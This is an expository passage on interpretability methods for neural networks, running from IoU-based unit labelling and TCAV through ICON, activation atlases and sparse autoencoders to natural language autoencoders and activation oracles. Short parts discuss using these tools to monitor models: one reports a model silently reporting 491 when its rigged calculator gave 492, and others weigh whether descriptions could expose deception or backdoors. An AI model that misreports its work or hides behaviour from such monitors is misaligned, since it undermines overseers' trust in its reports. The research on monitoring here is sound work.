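IoU is short for "intersection over union". Suppose a unit's active region covers 100 pixels, the outlines of dogs cover 200, and 60 pixels lie in both. The two regions together cover 240 pixels, so the IoU is 60/240, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues add up the areas over all the relevant images before dividing, and call the unit a detector for the concept if the result exceeds 0.04.

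*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this threshold surprisingly low and says that nobody has explained it. Two regions of equal size would pass if they shared about 8% of their area. The low threshold is partly excusable because the active region is small by construction. Even if that region lay entirely inside a concept that covers ten times the area, the IoU would be only 0.10. But despite the low threshold, only a small fraction of units pass, even in the network that Bau and colleagues found most interpretable.

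Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) gives a similar reason for reusing the threshold of 0.04 on chest X-rays, with eight kinds of abnormality as the concepts. This is a decent defence of the threshold for comparing networks, but not for deciding whether a particular unit detects dogs.

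Human raters give some idea of how good the labels are. Bau and colleagues showed people the most strongly activating patches for units that earlier raters had found interpretable, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. In the last layer tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because the labelled dataset had too few simple colours and textures to choose from.

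The same method also produced evidence that single units are special. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a matching change to the next layer would leave the network's outputs unchanged. Yet the number of distinct concepts matched by a unit fell by 80%. If every direction were about equally meaningful, the number should have stayed roughly the same.

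### Concept activation vectors

Neither a probe nor an IoU score shows whether stripes affect a network's recognition of zebras. Kim and colleagues designed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to measure this.

The analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs them all through the network and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

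Next she takes a set of zebra photographs and, for each one, computes the gradient g of the network's zebra score with respect to the activation. The gradient has one number per unit, which is the rate at which the zebra score would rise if that unit's activation rose slightly. Multiplying the matching numbers in g and v and adding the results gives g·v, the rate at which the zebra score would rise if the whole activation moved towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which g·v is positive.

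Suppose the layer has only two units, v is (0.8, 0.6), and there are four zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient g | g·v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.3) | −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.30 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70 |

Three of the four results are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. Moving the activation by 0.1 along v would raise the first photograph's zebra score by about 0.08 and lower the third's by about 0.03. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the results, not their sizes, so it would still be 3/4 if the second result were 0.0028 instead of 0.28.

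A score of 3/4 also means little on its own. The direction (1, 0), which follows the first unit, gets 3/4 from the same gradients. And the classifier will produce a vector even if the "concept" examples are random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the score they expect from a meaningless direction. In one layer of one of their networks, a vector for "dotted" scored highly for zebras but failed this test. With 500 runs, however, an average of 0.53 could pass if the scores varied by around 0.2, so the size of the score still matters.

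Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two standard image networks, one of them the InceptionV1 network that contains the cat-and-car unit. Many results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of stripes for zebras. One of the less comfortable results was that the concept "female" mattered to the class "apron", though neither network had any label for sex. Testing for the concept directly revealed this quickly, while an auditor looking through photographs of aprons might have missed it.

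They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the scores were fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight at grade 1. A list of top-activating images probably would not have led her to such a specific complaint.

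Analysts who use concept vectors still need to look at data. To check a vector, Kim and colleagues sort new photographs by how closely their activations align with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes. This suggests that the vector had encoded business clothes, which may not be what the analyst meant by "CEO". Vectors can mix concepts that occur together, and different probe datasets can give different vectors for the same concept.

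### Concepts that fill a region

TCAV assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is often no reason to expect this. For example, training a network to distinguish zebras, tigers, lions and cows does not require it to separate the striped animals, as a group, from the plain ones.

Suppose a layer's activations for zebras lie near (1, 1), those for tigers near (−1, −1), those for lions near (1, −1) and those for cows near (−1, 1). These points form a square, and a straight line can cut off any one corner, so the next layer can easily identify each animal. But no straight line separates zebras and tigers from lions and cows, so a linear probe for stripes would fail even though the activations for striped and plain animals don't overlap.

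A concept activation region can have several separate parts, such as one around the zebras and another around the tigers. Crabbé and van der Schaar define the density of the concept at an activation h as

ρ(h) = average κ(h, striped example) − average κ(h, plain example)

where κ is a function that is large when two activations are close together. Where ρ is positive, striped examples are locally in the majority. For speed, they draw the actual boundary with a support vector classifier, which doesn't have to compare h with every example. A class's score is then the share of its examples that fall inside the region.

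On held-out examples, these regions identified concepts more accurately than single directions did, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the class scores with human annotations of how often each concept occurs in each class. The region scores correlated with the annotations at 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

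This comparison favours regions, because the region score directly estimates how often the class shows the concept, whereas TCAV estimates how more of the concept would change the class score. One of TCAV's supposed mistakes was to associate American crows with yellow wings. Crows don't have yellow wings, but the network's crow score might still rise with the activation for yellow wings.

The region score also says less about what the network uses, since it involves no gradient. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Their classifiers could recover the grade that doctors assign to such cancers with 90–100% accuracy, and higher grades went with predicted deaths. They conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But its inputs included the two Gleason scores from which doctors calculate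 the grade, so the grade might be easy to recover whether or not the network used it. (They also used a straight boundary in this case, so it isn't evidence that concepts need regions.)

### Removing a concept and steering with it

The main objection to testing named concepts is that a network may never use what a probe can decode. In the networks that counted objects, probes easily decoded the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. TCAV partly meets this objection because the gradient depends on what later layers do with the activation. But the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the activation, and a vector for stripes may also contain something else zebras have in common.

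A more direct test is to remove the concept and watch the network's behaviour. To remove the part of an activation that lies along v, the analyst computes

h′ = h − (h·v)v

With v = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (2, 1), the score h·v is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2v from h leaves h′ = (0.24, −0.32), which has a score of zero. She then runs the remaining layers on h′. If the network still recognises zebras just as well, it probably wasn't relying on that direction at that layer.

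*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja) gives two reasons to distrust deletion tests. First, it is often unclear what counts as deleting a concept, since setting a value to zero may leave some of the concept behind or damage others. Second, no real photograph may produce the altered activation, and nobody knows how a network should behave in that case. Later components also sometimes compensate for the deletion, as Hu and colleagues found in language models. A change in the output is therefore better evidence than no change, but neither is conclusive.

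Removing the concept from the input avoids some of these problems. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions printed on the photographs, and trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were wrong. A network could learn to use the caption, the object, or both. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the object. Accuracy on taxis stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions improved as the training captions became less reliable, as expected, since a network gains little from using captions that are often wrong.

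TCAV scores closely followed these results. People did not learn them from heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. Fifty volunteers who saw heatmaps for two of the networks picked the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is one of the better arguments for concept scores, though a dataset with three classes and printed captions is much simpler than most things people want to audit.

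Steering adds the concept instead of removing it, by replacing h with h + αv for a chosen amount α. TCAV's g·v measures how fast the output changes when α is tiny, so steering extends the same test to changes large enough to see. It also works on language models, as Golden Gate Claude showed. But because concepts are correlated, steering one can also change related ones, and Rane and colleagues cite studies in which this had unwanted side effects.

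### Dividing the credit among concepts

Rane and colleagues think much of the trouble comes from testing one concept at a time. Suppose most melanoma photographs in the auditor's collection happen to show a band-aid. A network that recognises melanoma but ignores band-aids will have different activations for melanoma and for harmless moles. A probe can use this difference to predict band-aids, so the network will appear to detect them because of how the auditor collected her photographs.

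ICON decomposition, a method from an August 2026 preprint, analyzes all the named concepts together with the correct diagnosis. It divides up the variance of a layer's activations, meaning how much they differ from one input to another. First, it finds a weighted mix of concepts and a direction in the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts the variance this pair accounts for and looks for another pair, repeating until new pairs add very little. It then divides each pair's share of the variance among the original concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept receives only the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.

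Suppose a person's sex alone explains 20% of the variance along some direction, income alone explains 8%, and the two together explain 21%. If sex has the larger weight, ICON credits it with 20% and income with 1%. In the opposite order, income would get 8% and sex 13%. We can't tell from the data which division is right, because either variable could explain the same 7% of the variance. Rane and colleagues chose their rule to avoid false positives, but it sometimes gives too little credit to the weaker of two real influences.

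The shares of the concepts, the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder add up to one at every layer. The auditor can tell from the remainder when her list of concepts is inadequate, though not what is missing from it. Probes and TCAV provide no comparable measure.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin-cancer networks. They pasted the rim of a microscope lens onto between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs and trained a network on each version. Across these networks, the lens's share of ICON's total for all named concepts and diagnoses in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%. They also tested the network trained without the lens, which couldn't have learned to use it as a shortcut, on sets of photographs in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. ICON's figure for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's figure grew with the correlation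 and reached 12%. The TCAV figures stayed high and fluctuated.

ICON also did well on simulated images in which Rane and colleagues knew which concepts mattered. On a scale from 0 (credit divided perfectly) to 1 (completely wrong), its error in two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best rivals. At the final output, a standard regression measure was very slightly better than ICON. The comparison somewhat favors ICON, because the researchers defined a concept's true importance as its share of the variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON estimates exactly this quantity, while probes and TCAV don't.

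Their most useful example involves brain scans. They trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from other people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe suggested that the network had learned about sex, several health measures and drinking itself. ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex. The researchers then retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%. So most of the network's apparent ability to detect binge drinking seems to have come from detecting sex. The retraining is much stronger evidence than either the probe's score or ICON's, but ICON's result was specific enough to suggest running that test.

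A second network estimated people's age from brain scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to age and less than 1% to the other named concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe's highest-ranking concepts apart from age were employment status and sex. Employment status is easy to predict from age, since older people are more likely to have retired. In a separate statistical test, the network's estimates depended slightly on three concepts besides age, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

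ICON still analyses correlations, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with other tests. It assumes that concepts are linear, so it may miss much of what a concept activation region would find. If the network uses an unlabelled property that correlates with sex, ICON may wrongly indicate that the network uses sex. It can only test concepts that somebody has thought to name.

### Whether concepts add up to the output

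An explanation could list concepts that a network does use and still leave out most of what determines its answer. Kumar and Ahuja studied this problem in a paper for CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. They tested methods that find concepts automatically instead of starting from ones a person names. Most of these methods present concepts much as TCAV does, as directions illustrated with pictures and given importance scores.

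Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation faithful if someone could use it to reproduce the network's output. Their measure, SURF, tests this with a simple calculation. For each class, it multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by the importance the explanation gives it, and adds up the results. It compares these totals with the network's class scores, then converts the totals to probabilities and compares those with the network's probabilities. The error in the probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog", and the explanation implies 0.9 and 0.1, the error is 0.2.

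They first checked the measure. A perfect explanation, taken from the network's own final layer, had an error of 0. The error rose to 0.862 when they randomised the importance scores, and to 0.883 when they also randomised the directions. Two earlier measures failed this check. One still gave a perfect faithfulness score when the importance scores were random, because it did not use them. The other rated a completely random explanation above the perfect one in some respects.

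Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a network that recognises objects, with five concepts for each class. A sparse autoencoder did best, with an error of 0.195. The worst method had an error of 0.932, and two others had errors of 0.878 and 0.882, about the same as the random explanation. ICE picked the same top class as the network for 98.9% of images, but it got the probabilities badly wrong, with an error of 0.628. A test that compared only the top class would have rated it almost perfect. On a network that estimates age from faces, the autoencoder's explanation was off by an average of 3.67 years, and the only other method that could run was off by 32.6.

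Part of the reason is that most of these methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. Concepts found in pictures of pianos may give misleading scores on a picture of a lobster, and SURF counts errors on every class. Kumar and Ahuja defend simple addition as the standard because a person reading the explanation can't be expected to do a complicated calculation in her head, though this standard could be too strict for the methods designed to combine concepts in more complicated ways.

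These results cover only the final layer and don't test TCAV. TCAV's claim is also more modest, since it doesn't imply that stripes and a few other concepts add up to the zebra score, though people can easily read it that way. In the worked example, a score of 3/4 means that moving the activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for three of the four photographs. Stripes could still account for most of the zebra score or hardly any of it.

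## The case for other interfaces

The methods described so far limit what the auditor can see. Top-activating photographs come only from her own collection, and a probe or TCAV score covers only a concept she already had in mind.

Some researchers therefore turn the network's activations into explanations in the form of pictures, entries from a learned dictionary, or English sentences. The auditor can browse these before she has chosen a concept. But a generated picture or sentence may contain things the network never represented.

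### Maps of activations

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the activations of InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car unit. Researchers could already draw a picture of the activations for a single photograph, but nobody can compare a million of these pictures by eye. An activation atlas shows one picture for each group of similar activations.

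Carter and colleagues ran one million photographs from the training data through the network and kept one activation from each, at a random position in the photograph. They used UMAP, a program that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map, to give each activation a position. Then they laid a grid over the map and averaged the activations in each cell. To draw a cell, a computer adjusts the pixels of an image little by little to increase

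(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

where v is the cell's average activation and h is the activation that the image produces. This is the usual score h·v, multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. Suppose v has length 1 and n is 2. An image whose activation has length 10 but points 60 degrees away from v has h·v = 5, and it scores 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. An image whose activation has length 4 and points exactly along v scores 4. The second image wins because direction counts for more than size.

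Each cell also has a label, the class its activations support most. The calculation resembles TCAV's g·v, with the activation in place of the concept vector.

In the atlas for a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner. Below them are fur and the backs of animals, then legs and feet, bare ground, sand, and finally water. Another region shows people, although very few of the network's classes are kinds of people. The labels there are objects such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". An auditor who tested only the network's list of classes would not have found that region.

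The researchers compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". One picture on the shark side looked like white teeth and a pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the image as "great white shark". When they used a larger baseball, the network classified it as "baseball".

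They then tried ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 photographs. About two in five photographs switched to the intended class, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working just by covering part of the animal. Carter and colleagues admit that many pairs of classes yield no such patch and that a systematic search would find better ones. But they got the idea of using a baseball from the atlas, and a tool for exploring should help people find ideas like this.

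An atlas still omits any activation that none of its million photographs produces. Averaging can also mislead. If a cell contains the activations [1, 0] and [0, 1], its average is [0.5, 0.5], which might not match anything the network ever computes. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid can hide important features in this way, and that UMAP's settings can change the layout. Similar features appear in different places on the maps of different layers, so it is hard to follow a feature from layer to layer. It is also hard to compare two slightly different networks. The atlas loses information about how units combine, so it is little help in reasoning about combinations absent from the sample.

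### Dictionaries to browse

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can also serve as an interface. The auditor can go from an activation to the descriptions of its active entries, or from an entry to the texts that activate it. She may also find concepts she hadn't thought of.

The usefulness of this approach came into dispute in 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that results were disappointing when researchers used an autoencoder to detect or steer with a concept they had already named, and encouraging when they used it to suggest concepts they didn't know.

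Two large comparisons tested autoencoders on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations and on the corresponding autoencoder entries. The entries gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four simpler methods that detected them better than autoencoders did, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. For steering, asking the model to mention the concept also worked better than turning up an autoencoder entry.

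The results for detection are not very surprising, because an autoencoder's entries are computed from the activation. They can't contain more information about the text than the activation does, and they usually lose some. A probe trained on the original activation therefore starts with an advantage, though it can't produce a list of concepts worth testing.

Peng and colleagues cite their earlier work on news headlines as an example. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the entries that best predicted how many readers engaged, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions served as hypotheses, such as that headlines about protest get more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. In another example, researchers used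 a closely related method to study how a model adds 36 and 59. They found that one entry for a units digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50 together lead to 95, which would have been hard to guess in advance.

The best part of the argument is that an entry with errors can still lead to a reliable finding. If an entry labelled "protest" misses some headlines about protests, a detector built on it will fail. But someone who only got the idea of protest from it can go back to the headlines and check whether protest predicts engagement.

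This protects the auditor against bad suggestions but not missing ones. Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data showed that an autoencoder can miss most of the true features. An auditor could still find surprises in a dictionary that incomplete, but finding nothing alarming in it would offer little reassurance.

The line between known and unknown concepts is also less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Jiang and colleagues' searches showed that autoencoder tags can do well even when the researcher specifies a property in advance. All five people who wrote the position paper also wrote the headline study, so some of the evidence for their view comes from their own method. I think the division is still a sensible rule of thumb for deciding when to try a sparse autoencoder, though it isn't a strict limit on what one can do.

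### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A dictionary limits the auditor to the entries it contains. Suppose a language model has written the first line of a couplet, and the entries "rabbit" and "words rhyming with 'it'" are active. The auditor has to infer that the model may be planning to end the second line with "rabbit", whereas a sentence could express this directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, for describing a language model's activations in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone.

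The verbaliser starts with a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one place in the prompt, the researchers replace the numbers that would normally represent a word with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser writes four or five snippets of text, under 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a final calculation converts its last activation into a guess at the original activation.

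If h is the original activation, z is now the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess, training tries to reduce the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The squared error is the squared distance between the activation and the guess. The researchers first rescale every activation to length one, so the guess only has to match their direction. They report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If the average squared error is 0.15 and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give 0.

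This loss does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, training was unstable, and some early runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser learns to write such a list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation from the list. After this stage, the pair typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

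The next stage is reinforcement learning. To train the versions it has released for public models, Anthropic has the verbaliser write several descriptions of each activation. Descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to the original activation earn more reward, and the verbaliser becomes more likely to write similar ones. A penalty discourages it from straying too far from the style it learned at the start. The reconstructor also trains on the new descriptions. The NLAs in the paper explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations.

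When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the snippets or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the pair has not developed a private code. The verbaliser sometimes quotes sentences from the text the model has read, but it can't copy out everything because the researchers train on texts longer than a description is allowed to be.

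NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a public model from Google, took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors. Describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which tokens to describe. A linear probe could cover the whole transcript with a tiny fraction of the compute.

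### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also edit a description and see how the edit affects the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

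They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted the original from the edited one to get a direction Δ. They then steered Opus at the line break by replacing its activation h with

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives the direction length one, so α sets the size of the change relative to the size of the activation. When α was 0.5 or more, Opus ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

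The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers could use the layer at which earlier work had located the planning.

This experiment is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model, but weaker evidence that the original description was right. A direction made from text that repeatedly mentions mice might push any model towards the word "mouse", whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit".

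A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered with the difference. Opus gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than when they steered with a random direction. The edit did not mention any particular number for Opus to repeat. However, the underlying behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

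Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading. The edited direction may encode the message "even numbers are penalised" and affect the model much as a sentence in the prompt would. The state would then affect the model's choice, but it could be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

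### True themes and false details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. When given activations from a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser correctly identified the theme but named a source that the text didn't mention. Anthropic's researchers found that claims about themes were more often supported than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

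They followed this advice when Opus 4.6 misreported a result. The correct answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculator to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that. The researchers then used a separate method to trace which internal features contributed to the answer. They found one for "ends with 91" that was already active while Opus read the problem, which supported the NLA's explanation.

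*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for public models. One language model tried to answer questions using only the NLAs' descriptions. Another split the descriptions into separate claims and compared each with the original text.

| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly (%) | True continuation picked from ten (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) |
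|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

One example shows how these seemingly contradictory figures can both be true. The original text gave the musician Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about to finish giving someone's real name, but its suggestions included "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". That is enough information to pick the true continuation out of ten candidates, but not to work out the name itself.

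The last column probably overstates how much of a description of the activation is false. It counts a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so it may count correct claims about what the model is planning. Still, the rates are too high to rely on any single detail.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three public models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for its Claude models. The two groups used different models and judges, so they may both be right about their own NLAs, but neither found that training made the descriptions more truthful.

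Lek and colleagues give an example of an informative description that the loss doesn't reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left average to zero, so a reconstructor that must give a single answer has an expected loss of 2 with or without the description. They propose a variant, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", "horizontal" helps by ruling out "up". In their tests, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims, but it still doesn't reward truth directly.

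Šekrst and Geld think reconstruction itself is the wrong test. A library shelf mark lets a reader find a book without describing its contents. Similarly, a description might let the reconstructor find the right activation while being wrong about what the activation does. They contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If their explanation had been wrong, the answer might not have changed as predicted. An NLA's training includes no comparable check.

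*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026, draft) tested this worry on one released NLA. It passed different descriptions through the reconstructor and compared how close each result came to the real activation. The NLA's own description came closer than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than a copy of itself with one claim replaced by a false one only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that difference from 50% could easily be due to chance.

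The second test may be a little harsh. Denamganaï treats the NLA's own description as true, so some of the replaced claims may already have been false, which would push the result towards 50%. But Anthropic found something similar by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, though the pattern was too noisy to be used to identify which claims in a given description were true.

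The most direct remedy is to reward true claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a final 50 rounds of training that used a language model as a judge, rewarding claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalising false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that they mentioned artificially added concepts less often. When the same reward was used throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. However, the judge can only check claims about the text. It can't check whether the model being explained is planning a rhyme or trying to deceive someone, which are the kinds of claims an auditor most wants to trust.

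### Asking a question about an activation

The description an NLA's verbaliser produces may leave out what the auditor cares about. She could instead use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. She gives it one or more activations and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and it answers in words.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four language models. They put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt for each activation v, and early in the oracle's processing they replace the placeholder's own activation h with

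h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The added part always has the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations of very different sizes. Training used about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, answering yes/no questions about a text, and predicting up to twenty tokens before or after the given activations.

In the most striking test, the researchers asked oracles about models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. That result is impressive for a single plain question, but the oracle still failed about four times out of five. The researchers wrote two versions of the question, chose the better one using separate examples, and reported its result.

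When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. In one case, the researchers asked an oracle why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did. The oracle made up an explanation about users choosing "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. These oracles were trained on a narrow set of questions, so better ones may be more reliable. But any question gives an oracle details it can use to produce a plausible but false answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, a "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted description that mentions Russian. Anthropic's researchers give this as one reason to prefer NLAs when they have only a vague idea of what went wrong, along with the difficulty of turning such an idea into a precise question.

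*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises a different problem. An oracle may infer the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. Suppose it recovers the words "a dull, endless film" and correctly reports that the sentiment is negative. The oracle may have made that judgement itself, in which case its answer doesn't show whether the original model had made it. Training the oracle to predict neighbouring tokens presumably makes this easier. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum of the activation's values.

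### What can be put into words

An activation may contain information that no description captures. Even when an NLA explains 0.8 of the variance, nobody knows how much of the remaining fifth the model uses.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens finds the concepts that an activation is "poised to verbalize" by measuring the activation's average effect on later outputs across many contexts. The researchers argue that the model can report these concepts and reason with them, but that most of its processing is not accessible in this way. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the reportable concepts appear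 in a band of intermediate layers.

If that is right, an interface that relied on the model's ability to report its own states would miss most of what it does. This doesn't settle what an NLA can find, since its verbaliser is a separate copy with training of its own. Bazzani and Mossing found that one could bring out things the original model failed to report. They gave Qwen3-8B essays by learners of English and asked for the writer's native language, using 32 versions of the question. For almost every version, Qwen answered more accurately when it saw NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it saw the essay itself. The same was true for the age of a blogger and the period of a book. (Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model could simply have asked it.)

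An NLA can also miss information because of which layer it reads. Bazzani and Mossing's basic NLA read only layer 24, but on six models with a secret word, it revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. A version that read 28 layers at once did better on these models. But reading more layers won't help if the information is in a form that the verbaliser can't express. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though researchers could detect it in the activations by other means.

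## Concepts missing from the data

An auditor can carefully inspect many photographs, documents or replies and still miss an important concept because it isn't in any of them. The probe dataset may contain no example of it. The training data may only imply it, or encode it in a form that nobody can read. The concept may affect the model's behavior without appearing in its replies. Some units also respond when a concept is absent, so the photographs that activate them most are the least likely to show it.

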